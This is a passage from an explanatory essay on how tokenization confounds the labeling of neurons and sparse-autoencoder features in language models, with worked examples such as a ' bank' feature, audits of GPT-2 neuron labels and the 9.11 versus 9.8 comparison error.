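# When feature labels name a meaning but the feature follows a string: tokenization as a confound in interpretability

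## Tokens, features and labels

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. As a model processes a passage, thousands of internal numbers change. Researchers look for units among these numbers that respond to one recognisable thing, and give each unit a short name, such as "Arabic script", "Olympic athletes" or "deception". Other people then rely on the names. An auditor may watch the "deception" unit for signs of lying, or switch it off and see whether the model's answers change.

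A feature's label can name a meaning when the feature actually responds to a string. Words and their meanings usually occur together, so a feature that responds to the string "Olympic" and one that responds to the idea of Olympic sport will be active on nearly the same passages. Someone who looks only at those passages could give both features the same label, which would be wrong for one of them. The string is a confound because it varies with the meaning and can produce the same evidence by itself. The problem begins with tokenization, which determines the form in which text enters the model.

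### From text to token numbers

A language model receives only numbers, not letters. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, groups of digits or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with its number in a list called the vocabulary. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the number 2266 for " red" with a space in front and 7738 for "Red" at the start of a sentence. Other tokenizers use different numbers.

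Most current models use byte-pair encoding to build their vocabulary. The procedure starts with single characters or bytes and a large sample of text. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, joins them into a new piece, and adds that piece to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps, usually tens of thousands of times. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order. Frequent words therefore tend to stay whole, while rare ones tend to be split into fragments. For example, " together" is often a single token, but *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recounts a case in which "Libertarian" was split into "Libert" and "arian".

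Spaces and capitals affect how a word is split as much as rarity does. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, point out that " together" may be one token while the same word without the space becomes "to" and "gether". In cl100k, a tokenizer OpenAI released in 2022, they counted 5,178 words that are one token either with or without the leading space but several tokens in the other form. When capitalized forms are included, 771 of the 10,000 most frequent English words occupy six vocabulary entries each.

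" Paris" in the middle of a sentence and "paris" in a web address have unrelated token numbers, so the model has to learn from its training text that they refer to the same city. Conversely, " bank" gets the same number in a story about a river as in a story about a mortgage.

Some tokenizers reduce the duplication. Land and Meister tested schemes that mark word boundaries and capitals with separate codes, partly inspired by what outsiders have reconstructed of the tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude models. Under the scheme with codes for capitals, "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can share their main vocabulary entry, but the two meanings of "bank" still share an entry as well.

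### The state at a token position

Each token number selects a row of values that the model learned in training, and this row is the model's first internal state at that token's position. The state then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to the state, then a block of neurons processes the result and adds its own output. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the state at each position is a list of 3,584 numbers.

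After a few layers, the state at a position holds more than that position's token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how early layers reassemble a split word, producing a representation of the whole word at the position of its last piece. In 2022, researchers had already found neurons that respond to the rejoined "Libertarian". In the same way, the state at " bank" can come to include the fact that the sentence is about a river. A label that names a meaning can therefore be accurate. But the state contains the token's identity before it contains context, so a unit that takes the state as input may depend on either or both.

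The simplest unit to examine is a neuron, whose activation is one number at each token position. Neurons are often hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons.

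Researchers use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, to recover those directions. An SAE is a small second network that they train on the states of the language model, whose own weights stay fixed. It has two halves. The encoder turns a state x into a much longer list f of feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds the state from that list:

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

W holds one row of weights for each feature, b holds one offset for each feature, and c is an offset that both halves share. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is silent unless the state matches its row of W strongly enough. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the rebuilt state x̂ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following loss small:

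L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real state and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Training also has to limit the length of the columns of D. Otherwise, it could reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to compensate. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations at each position.

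Bricken and colleagues expanded a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in this way, using eight billion recorded states. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an SAE that expands the 3,584 numbers in each Gemma-2-9B state into 16,384 features. They note that typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's features are active on any one input.

Neither term of the loss measures meaning, so if one direction helps to rebuild the state wherever a certain token occurs, training can produce a feature for that token. Bricken and colleagues saw many such features in their smallest dictionaries, including one that was active on the token " P", the first piece of words like " Pattern". In larger dictionaries, several features replaced it, each active on " P" in a different kind of context. One of their dictionaries had more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

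### How a feature gets its label

Naming 16,384 features by hand is impractical, so language models do most of the naming. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a typical naming run in enough detail to follow.

1. The researchers ran text through the model, recorded each feature's activation at every token, and kept the passages with the highest values. These are the top-activating examples. They took 40 for each feature, each with 32 tokens of context around the active token.
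2. They gave the 40 passages to GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, which wrote a description of what the passages had in common. That description is the label.
3. They tested the label on 100 passages: 50 on which the feature was active, spread over weak and strong activations, and 50 on which it was silent. A language model had to work out from the label alone which were which.

The run covered 540 features and cost about $50, of which $45 went on the testing.

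Details vary between laboratories. Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict the activation at every token, 540 predictions for each feature, and compared the predictions with the true values by rank correlation. They also drew passages from the whole range of activation, because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one when a researcher looks only at the strongest examples. Users of labels also differ in how much they rely on them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents, treats its feature labels as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

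In the second step, a feature that follows a string can get a label that names a meaning. Suppose all 40 passages contain the same word and concern the same subject. The labelling model could then describe the feature by the word or by the subject, and it has to pick one. Some pipelines also show it passages on which the feature is inactive, but if those come from random text, they will usually lack both the word and the subject, so they do not help it choose.

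Kim and colleagues saw this error often enough to create a category for it, "Missed Syntax", which covers labels that leave out a shared surface pattern such as a subword or an ending. Of the 233 features they checked closely, 16 fell into this category. Their software had steered reviewers towards difficult features, so this proportion is not an estimate of how common the error is. Human reviewers can also miss these patterns. One of the three interpretability researchers who used the software remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones.

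### String-driven and meaning-driven features

A feature is string-driven if it responds to a token or sequence of tokens regardless of what the text means in context. A feature is meaning-driven if it responds to a meaning across different wordings and does not respond when those wordings appear without that meaning.

A feature labeled with a meaning may respond when that meaning is absent (a false positive) or fail to respond when it is present (a miss). Bricken and colleagues call a feature specific if it has few false positives and sensitive if it has few misses. A feature that follows a string but is labeled with a meaning will usually show both errors when tested on suitable text, because most strings have more than one use and most meanings can be worded in more than one way.

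Many features fall between the definitions. One of the features for "the" responds mainly to that word in mathematical prose, so describing it requires both the token and the context. The label "mathematics" would be wrong for nearly all the other words in a proof, and the label "the" would be wrong for most occurrences of "the" in English.

Researchers need a cruder rule to sort features in bulk. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a judge look at ten strong activations of each feature. The feature counts as a surface feature if a single rule about surface form, such as an exact token, a fixed phrase or a piece of markup, accounts for at least eight of the ten. It counts as semantic if one coherent concept fits at least six and no surface rule is sufficient by itself. This is a sensible first sort, but it cannot reveal misses because the judge never sees passages where the feature did not activate.

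Strings and meanings come apart in several ways, and the differences affect what a researcher should conclude.

One word may have several senses. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) give the example of "space", which is the same token in sentences about astronauts and about the gap between someone's teeth. They count a false positive when the same feature is the most active one for both senses. Context determines which sense is meant, and a model that interprets the sentence correctly has to represent the difference somewhere.

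The same subword may also occur in unrelated words. The " P" that begins " Pattern" can begin any other word starting with P that the tokenizer splits. "fr" is an abbreviation for French, but it also occurs in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Such a fragment often has no meaning of its own, and any meaning in its label probably comes from the word that was most frequent in the examples.

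Numbers raise a similar difficulty, because one string of digits can have several uses. The decimal 3.10 is smaller than 3.9, but Python version 3.10 comes after version 3.9. If a feature is active on "3.10" in both settings, it may reflect the digits or one of the uses, and we can't tell which from the string alone.

Spelling is a different case, because there the string is itself the thing the model has learned about. No letters reach the model, yet it picks up a good deal about how its tokens are spelled, and it needs this for rhymes and word puzzles. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list a feature with the label "Something that ends in 'it'". Kim and colleagues describe one that is active on tokens beginning with "sta", among them "station", "static" and "Stanford". As whole tokens these have three unrelated numbers, so the feature cannot be following any one of them.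 It depends on learned knowledge of spelling. (It also has a hole in it: a neighbouring feature covers "state".)

None of this makes a string-driven feature defective. A language model can use information about which token it has just received, and "the token ' bank'" is a good label for a feature that follows that token. The problem is a label that doesn't match the feature. Kim and colleagues apply the same principle when they attribute "Missed Syntax" to the language model that wrote the label rather than to the SAE.

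### A feature for " bank"

A wrong label can pass its test. Suppose a feature is active on the token " bank" in every context and inactive on all other tokens. Most of its top-activating examples concern money, and the labelling model gives it the label "financial institutions".

The test uses 20 passages. The feature is active on ten of them, nine about finance and one about a river. The other ten come from random text and contain neither the word nor any mention of lenders. The label leads to the correct prediction for the nine financial passages and all ten random ones, or 19 out of 20 (95%).

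A larger test could add ten passages about river banks and ten lender passages that use "credit union" or "mortgage company" instead of "bank". The feature would be active on every river passage, giving ten false positives, and inactive on every lender passage, giving ten misses.

| Passages | Feature | Correct under "financial institutions" | Correct under "the token ' bank'" |
|---|---|---|---|
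| 9 on finance, with the word | active | 9 | 9 |
| 1 on a river, with the word | active | 0 | 1 |
| 10 random | silent | 10 | 10 |
| 10 added, river banks | active | 0 | 10 |
| 10 added, lenders without the word | silent | 0 | 10 |
| All 40 | | 19 (47.5%) | 40 (100%) |

The score falls from 95% to 47.5%, although the feature has not changed. On the first 20 passages, the two labels differed by only one prediction, which most people would attribute to noise.

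Ordinary text rarely separates the two hypotheses, and a larger sample of it helps less than one might expect. If one silent passage in 200 is about lenders but avoids the word, a test with 50 random silent passages, as in the 2025 run, has only about a 22% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), and one such passage would lower the label's score by a single point out of 100. River passages do appear in random samples, but at one in ten of the active passages they lower the score by only five points. To tell the labels apart, a researcher has to find or write passages that have the word without the meaning, or the meaning without the word.

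## Neurons named from their strongest examples

Before SAEs, researchers named neurons, usually by reading the texts in a collection that activated each neuron most strongly. Later checks showed that many of these names, though they looked convincing, described the collection, or a few words in it, much better than they described the neuron.

### One neuron in three collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT adds a marker token to each input, and researchers often use the final state at that token, a list of 768 numbers, as a summary of the whole sentence. The team treated each of those numbers as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, picked neurons at random, and read the ten sentences on which each neuron had its highest values.

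In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have called 221 a neuron for song titles, for historical events or for people producing small objects, and the top sentences in that collection would have supported the label.

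This was typical. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-activating and which were random. For 25 neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four collections (the fourth was another sample of Wikipedia), each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. The team also tested 33 random directions, each a list of 768 arbitrary weights, and annotators found a pattern in 82% of those. So similarity among a unit's ten top-activating sentences is weak evidence that the unit represents anything.

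The explanation is mostly geometric. A sentence's activation is the dot product of its state x with a direction v, so the top-activating examples are the sentences that lie farthest along v. Each collection occupies its own region of the 768-dimensional space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from x alone. Within a region, sentences about similar things lie close together, so the ten farthest along v tend to come from one corner and resemble each other. That corner differs between collections, so a label based only on Quora questions describes one corner of the Quora region. Annotators also introduce errors of their own. One of the six found 1.6 patterns per set, while another found 0.56.

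Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions that held up across collections, but they used tokens as a stand-in for concepts. They sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs passed, against 1.7% by chance. In all four collections together, 1.9% passed, which is still far above chance. The quotation mark passed for the most neurons (125 of 768), followed by "can", "is" and "are". A count of tokens measures strings, so these directions are at least as good candidates for string-driven units as for meaning-driven ones. (The song questions for neuron 221 all contain doubled quotation marks, which may have had more to do with their rank than the songs did.)

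### GPT-4 labels for GPT-2

Two years later, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to name neurons and test those names. They applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. Each neuron went through three steps.

1. Explain: GPT-4 received passages as lists of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each token, and wrote a short label.
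2. Simulate: GPT-4 received the label and guessed the activation at every token of a set of passages.
3. Score: the researchers computed the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

With aᵢ for the real activation at token i, sᵢ for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages, the score is

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to it. Guesses that are all ten times too high can still score 1. The score depends heavily on the choice of passages. Five of the ten contained the neuron's top activations, and the other five were random.

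More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and the method did worse on larger models. OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

The team knew that many neurons could be following tokens. As a baseline, they used a lookup table that predicts a neuron's activation from the current token alone. Comparison with such baselines helped one of the researchers find neurons whose activation depended on more than the current token, including some that respond to similes. The project's code page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, also lists neuron clusters that labels explained well but tokens did not. The list's existence suggests these clusters were notable exceptions, though it gives no count.

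The same page describes a second token table, which requires no text at all. It multiplies a token's initial values by the weights through which the neuron receives its input:

input weight(t, n) = Σⱼ eₜⱼ gⱼ wⱼₙ

Here eₜ is the row of values for token t, g is a learned scaling in the neuron's layer, and wₙ holds the neuron's incoming weights. A large result means the token by itself raises the neuron's activation. The calculation leaves out what attention and earlier layers add, so it should be most informative early in the model.

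One of the researchers noticed that GPT-4's labels were often too broad, as one would expect if a neuron responds to a single word and the label names the word's category. Even a label that correctly identifies the token may not explain the neuron's function. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital or help to count sentences.

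Labels can also depend on which model writes them. Neuronpedia, a public website of labels for neurons and features, lists two labels for one unit in GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 Turbo's label is "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5's label, written with the same method, describes mentions of one basketball player, repeated digits, and patterns like those in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). Neuronpedia gives no score for either label.

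### An audit of the best-scoring labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 labels drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. Those 1,700 top-scoring labels covered about 0.6% of all neurons.

Each label got two sets of test sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence containing each. Sentences on which the neuron was not active counted as misses. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the label. Those that didn't fit counted as false positives. A small program checked labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to letters and was unreliable on them.

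On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fitted their labels. Of the strings that activated them, 50% fitted the label. Huang and colleagues combined the two figures into an F1 score (their harmonic mean), which averaged 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.

Among the 300 labels, simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so choosing a label that scored 0.95 over one that scored 0.82 would not have improved F1. All the labels scored between 0.8 and 1, though, and so narrow a range would weaken any correlation. When the researchers grouped 16 neurons with similar labels and trained a small classifier on their joint activations, F1 rose to 0.73. Groups of 16 random neurons reached 0.69 with the same kind of classifier, so most of that performance came from the classifier.

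Some of the errors suggest that the neurons follow particular tokens. The neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". One labeled as a neuron for reflexive pronouns was active on "themselves" but not on "herself", and one for four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003". These examples rule out the labels as written, but they can't show whether each neuron follows one or two tokens or a narrower meaning, such as groups of people or the mid-twentieth century.

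Such labels could score above 0.8 for the same reason that "financial institutions" passed its first test on the " bank" feature. The audit's example is a neuron labeled "year 2000 and 2001" that is active only on "2000". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random passages expose the mistake only about 0.5% of the time, whereas half of the sentences written to fit the label would contain "2001".

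Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their labels implied. In one example, they ran GPT-2 XL on the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which it completes correctly, but replaced a neuron's activation with the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

They built tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, concepts that covered about 80,000 of the labels. For each task they ranked neurons in three ways: at random, by the label's confidence score, and by how selectively each neuron activated on the relevant tokens. Then they replaced the activations of the top-ranked share of neurons. Neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as random ones, except on numbers, where they changed it somewhat more often. Neurons chosen by their activity on tokens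 changed it far more often than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. Changing a single neuron was not enough in any task.

So a record of which tokens activate a neuron was a better guide to its role than GPT-4's description. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the descriptions, because the token ranking came from the test inputs themselves. It also doesn't show that the neurons respond to strings rather than meanings, since the relevant tokens were also instances of the concept.

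### Neurons for tokens, sequences and positions

Other researchers looked for token neurons directly. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons specialized in single tokens and in n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. Larger models had more of these neurons, and the gap between large and small models was wider for longer sequences. Each layer's neurons covered mostly new n-grams, so the model keeps detecting strings after its first layer rather than switching entirely to meaning. A neuron for a two- or three-token sequence responds to a string, but no single token activates it, so a table of single tokens would describe it badly. The "Libertarian" neurons raise the same difficulty.

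The study also found neurons that follow neither strings nor meanings. Some were active only at the first few token positions, whatever the text. To find others, the researchers recorded whether each neuron was active (A) at each position T from 1 to 2,048 and computed the mutual information between the two:

I(A, T) = Σ p(a, t) · log[p(a, t) / (p(a) p(t))]

The measure is zero when position in the text has no bearing on whether the neuron is active. The study counted a neuron as positional if its value was above 0.05. It used Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, so the pattern could not come from one kind of text. A labelling model that saw only a positional neuron's top-activating examples from Wikipedia might well call it "introductions to articles".

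Some neurons are also connected to a token through their output. In 2023, researchers isolated a neuron in GPT-2 that raises the probability that the next word will be "an". The passages that activate such a neuron don't have to contain "an" up to that point, so a label that describes only those passages would leave out the one thing they have in common, which is the raised probability of "an" as the next word.

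By 2024, neurons looked like a poor unit for interpretability, because their labels were unreliable and few neurons reappeared when a model was retrained. *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* compared five models that differed only in their random starting values and found that 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the others. Much of the field moved to SAEs.

### The return to neurons in 2026

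Several groups have since gone back, with newer models and better tools. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons a model needs for one grammatical task, choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by its influence on the choice, kept the top k as a circuit C, and fixed every other neuron at its average activation. With m for the model's preference for the correct verb,

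faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron at its average. About 200 neurons brought this close to 1, roughly as few units as an SAE needs. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured neurons after the layer had mixed their outputs together. Measuring them before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

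A small circuit is easier to inspect, but its neurons may still respond to particular strings, since "parents" and "parent" differ in token as well as in number. Another test by Arora and colleagues is more informative, because the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer. The model takes that step internally, so these neurons do more than respond to a token in the input.

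Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two are counted separately because they can do different things in recent models. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the earlier GPT-2 labelling project at OpenAI, which counted about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure is rough and depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job.

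A neuron can have a single job that isn't semantic. Cammarata's own example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron began by following a string and came to respond to a meaning as well. The essay calls this growth recursive generalization and treats the additions as offshoots of a single job. The difference between the string and the meaning still matters for a label. If the neuron still responds to "iy", the label "home improvement" would describe its strongest examples well but would fail to predict its response to "Riyadh".

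Cammarata also found that activations that seem unrelated often predict an upcoming word. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated passages as well, because the tool used to judge the context considered only the preceding text. In many of those passages, the next word was "boat".

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), groups a neuron's activations by what they do in the model's computation and treats the similarity of the texts as "a secondary question". Most neurons in the model it studies, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare "Tornado" mode. Colorado has tornadoes, but the two words also share their last three letters, and the pairing alone doesn't show which link the model has learned.

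AI agents wrote the descriptions for this study. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a large improvement on 2023, but the wrong label for " bank" also did well against random text. A model could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions include what activates the neurons, but a passage full of Colorado place names would work equally well for a neuron that follows the place and one that follows the name.

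In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's state, which is always the same vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Yet one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, adds "John" both when the model is recalling the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is recalling the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label, written from the inputs that activate it, does not mention John. The neuron has two unrelated jobs when judged by its inputs, but only one when judged by its output, which is to promote the string "John", a name that the program and the person share.

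Critics have questioned how far the 2026 results extend. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations at each token, which raised prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed grew about twentyfold. When a token needs more neurons, more labels have to be right. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters returned to the choice of texts, which had already been a problem with BERT. Interpretability is meant partly to anticipate behaviour in unforeseen situations, where a label that holds on familiar text may not hold.

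*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) provides the best evidence that neurons can track more than words. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search, whereas a neuron that followed a few alarming words should do no better than a list of those words. The chosen neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

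## Strings with several meanings, from 9.11 to ambiguous words

The best-known example of a string with several uses is 9.11. When users ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, it often picks 9.11. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce looked for the cause in the model's neurons and found some with labels about Bible verses and the September 11 attacks.

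### Why 9.11 can look larger than 9.8

The tokenizer partly explains the error. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999 (Levy and Geva, 2024, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*), so it reads 9.8 as "9", ".", "8" and 9.11 as "9", ".", "11". The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to this split, saying that the model compares the final tokens, and 11 is more than 8. The survey says this comparison happens in "token-id space". That can't be literally right, because a token's ID only selects a row of learned values, though those values can include the fact that eleven is more than eight.

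Llama 3 8B is fairly good at comparing whole numbers. Levy and Geva gave it pairs between 0 and 999 that differ in one digit, and it chose the larger number 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. So the trouble with comparing 9.11 and 9.8 is probably that the model compares 11 and 8 as whole numbers instead of as eleven hundredths and eight tenths. The whole-number comparison would be correct for chapter and verse, software versions and dates.

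### The neurons labeled "Bible verses"

Transluce could search for neurons by meaning because it had labeled all of them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics, though the GPT-2 audit shows that a high simulation score guarantees little.

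A companion study, *Monitor* (2024) by Meng, Huang and colleagues, used the descriptions to examine the decimal question. Some of the neurons active on it were labeled for Bible verses, and others for the September 11 attacks. When the team set the activations of the Bible-verse neurons to zero, the model did better at comparing the decimals.

One possible explanation is that the string "9.11" also evokes the September 11 attacks or verse 11 of a ninth chapter, and these meanings interfere with the arithmetic. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model that partly treats the numbers as verses may rank 9.11 above 9.8.

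Alternatively, the neurons may respond to the format of a number, a separator and another number. Bible references have that format and are common in text, so they could dominate the top-activating examples and determine the label. The neurons would then activate on 9.11 for the same reason they activate on a verse reference, a version number or a date, regardless of any religious meaning. Switching them off could still improve the answer by weakening the model's tendency to treat the part after the point as a separate whole number.

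The improvement fits both readings. It shows that the neurons contribute to the error, but it can't confirm that their labels are right, because the team used those labels to choose the neurons.

Two features on Neuronpedia show how easily a label can name either a text's format or its subject. They come from an SAE for the same Llama model, not from Transluce's neurons. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the first "lists and sequences", while OpenAI's o4-mini describes it as responding to the numbers and colons in Bible-style verse references. It is active on 0.17% of tokens. If those were all verse references of three tokens each, the text would contain one about every 1,800 tokens. That seems far too many for a general collection, so the feature probably responds to other text too. The second feature is active about a fifth as often. Gemini labeled it "religious texts", and o4-mini's label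 lists chapter and verse markers such as "1:16", "Verse" and "v.". Because those markers include words as well as digits, this feature is less likely to follow only a number format.

Research on how models represent numbers gives some support to both readings. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six models to judge how similar pairs of numbers were. Their judgments mixed similarity in value with similarity as strings of digits. Telling the models that the digits were an integer reduced the mixing but did not remove it, so one interpretation of a digit string can affect a model's judgments even when the prompt specifies another.

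*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested comparisons across notations, such as 5.7 × 10² against 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly only 55% of the time, although its internal states contained enough information to identify the larger number about 95% of the time. The model can therefore represent the correct comparison internally and still give the wrong answer. Interference would produce that pattern, but so would other faults between the internal state and the output.

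### Number pairs that would separate the readings

To separate the two readings, a researcher needs inputs with the format but no biblical use, and inputs with the biblical use but no digits.

| Input | Neuron for Bible verses | Neuron for number, separator, number |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 or 9.11 | possibly active | active |
| 163.8 or 163.11 | silent | active |
| A screen ratio of 16:9 | silent | active |
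| "Genesis, chapter nine, verse eleven" | active | silent |

No book of the Bible has 163 chapters, so the pair 163.8 and 163.11 can't be verses, but it keeps the tokens that follow the first number in the original question. If the neurons labeled for Bible verses are active on this pair, and switching them off corrects the answer, they are much more likely to be responding to the format than to Bible verses. The pair 8.8 and 8.11 would be a similar test for the September 11 neurons, since it keeps the format and the final tokens but not the reference to September 11.

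Another pair, 9.80 and 9.11, tests whether the string "9.11" causes errors by itself. A model that compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers will get this pair right, because 80 is more than 11. If a model still chooses 9.11 as the larger number, something about that string is interfering. Each pair should also appear in both orders, in case the model tends to choose whichever number comes last.

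In a later study of the same error, *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given a question-and-answer prompt, compared 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11 incorrectly. It compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25 correctly. The success with 8.12 is hard to explain under either reading, because 8:7 and 8:12 are valid verse numbers and have the same format as the original pair. Both failures involve "11" after the point, but 10.11 is not the date of the attacks. With only five pairs, the shared "11" may be a coincidence.

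The wording of the prompt affected the model's answer more than the numbers did. When comparing 9.8 and 9.11, the model was always wrong in one prompt format and always right in another. Both prompts contain the string "9.11", so the string alone can't be enough to cause the error.

Sandoval's other results need caution. The study ran each main prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, so the runs mostly repeat a single observation. For other models it lists error rates such as 95% and 85% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. Its text and appendix also contradict each other about which prompt produces the correct answer. Sandoval corrected the original error by copying the output of one layer's attention from a successful run into a failing one, but this did not work for 10.9 and 10.11. Adjusting eight neurons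 failed even on the original pair. That doesn't contradict Transluce, because Sandoval chose those neurons by how much the prompt format changed their activation, not by their labels.

None of this tests whether the Bible-verse neurons respond to verses. Arora and colleagues' circuit-tracing method, developed partly at Transluce, could show which neurons contribute to the answer for each pair above.

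### The same word in two senses

Ambiguous words allow a larger test, because a dictionary records which uses count as different meanings. Minegishi and colleagues built such a test from Word-in-Context, a collection of sentence pairs in which both sentences contain the same target word. They kept only words that are a single token for GPT-2 small, which left 1,112 pairs. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different senses in the other half. For example, "space" has different senses in the sentences about astronauts and teeth, but an open "space" in the jungle and a "space" between the teeth count as the same sense.

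For each pair, the researchers did the following.

1. They put each sentence into a fixed template that includes the target word, and ran it through the language model.
2. They passed the model's state at the target word through an SAE.
3. They noted which feature had the highest activation, and checked whether it was the same feature for both sentences.

The top feature should change if and only if the sense changes. Recall is the share of same-sense pairs that have the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-sense pairs that have different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same sense.

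No single measure is enough to evaluate an SAE. If an SAE's top feature is random, the same one will almost never come up twice, so the SAE gets nearly perfect specificity and nearly zero recall. If the top feature depends only on the word, the SAE gets perfect recall and zero specificity. Accuracy is 50% in both cases.

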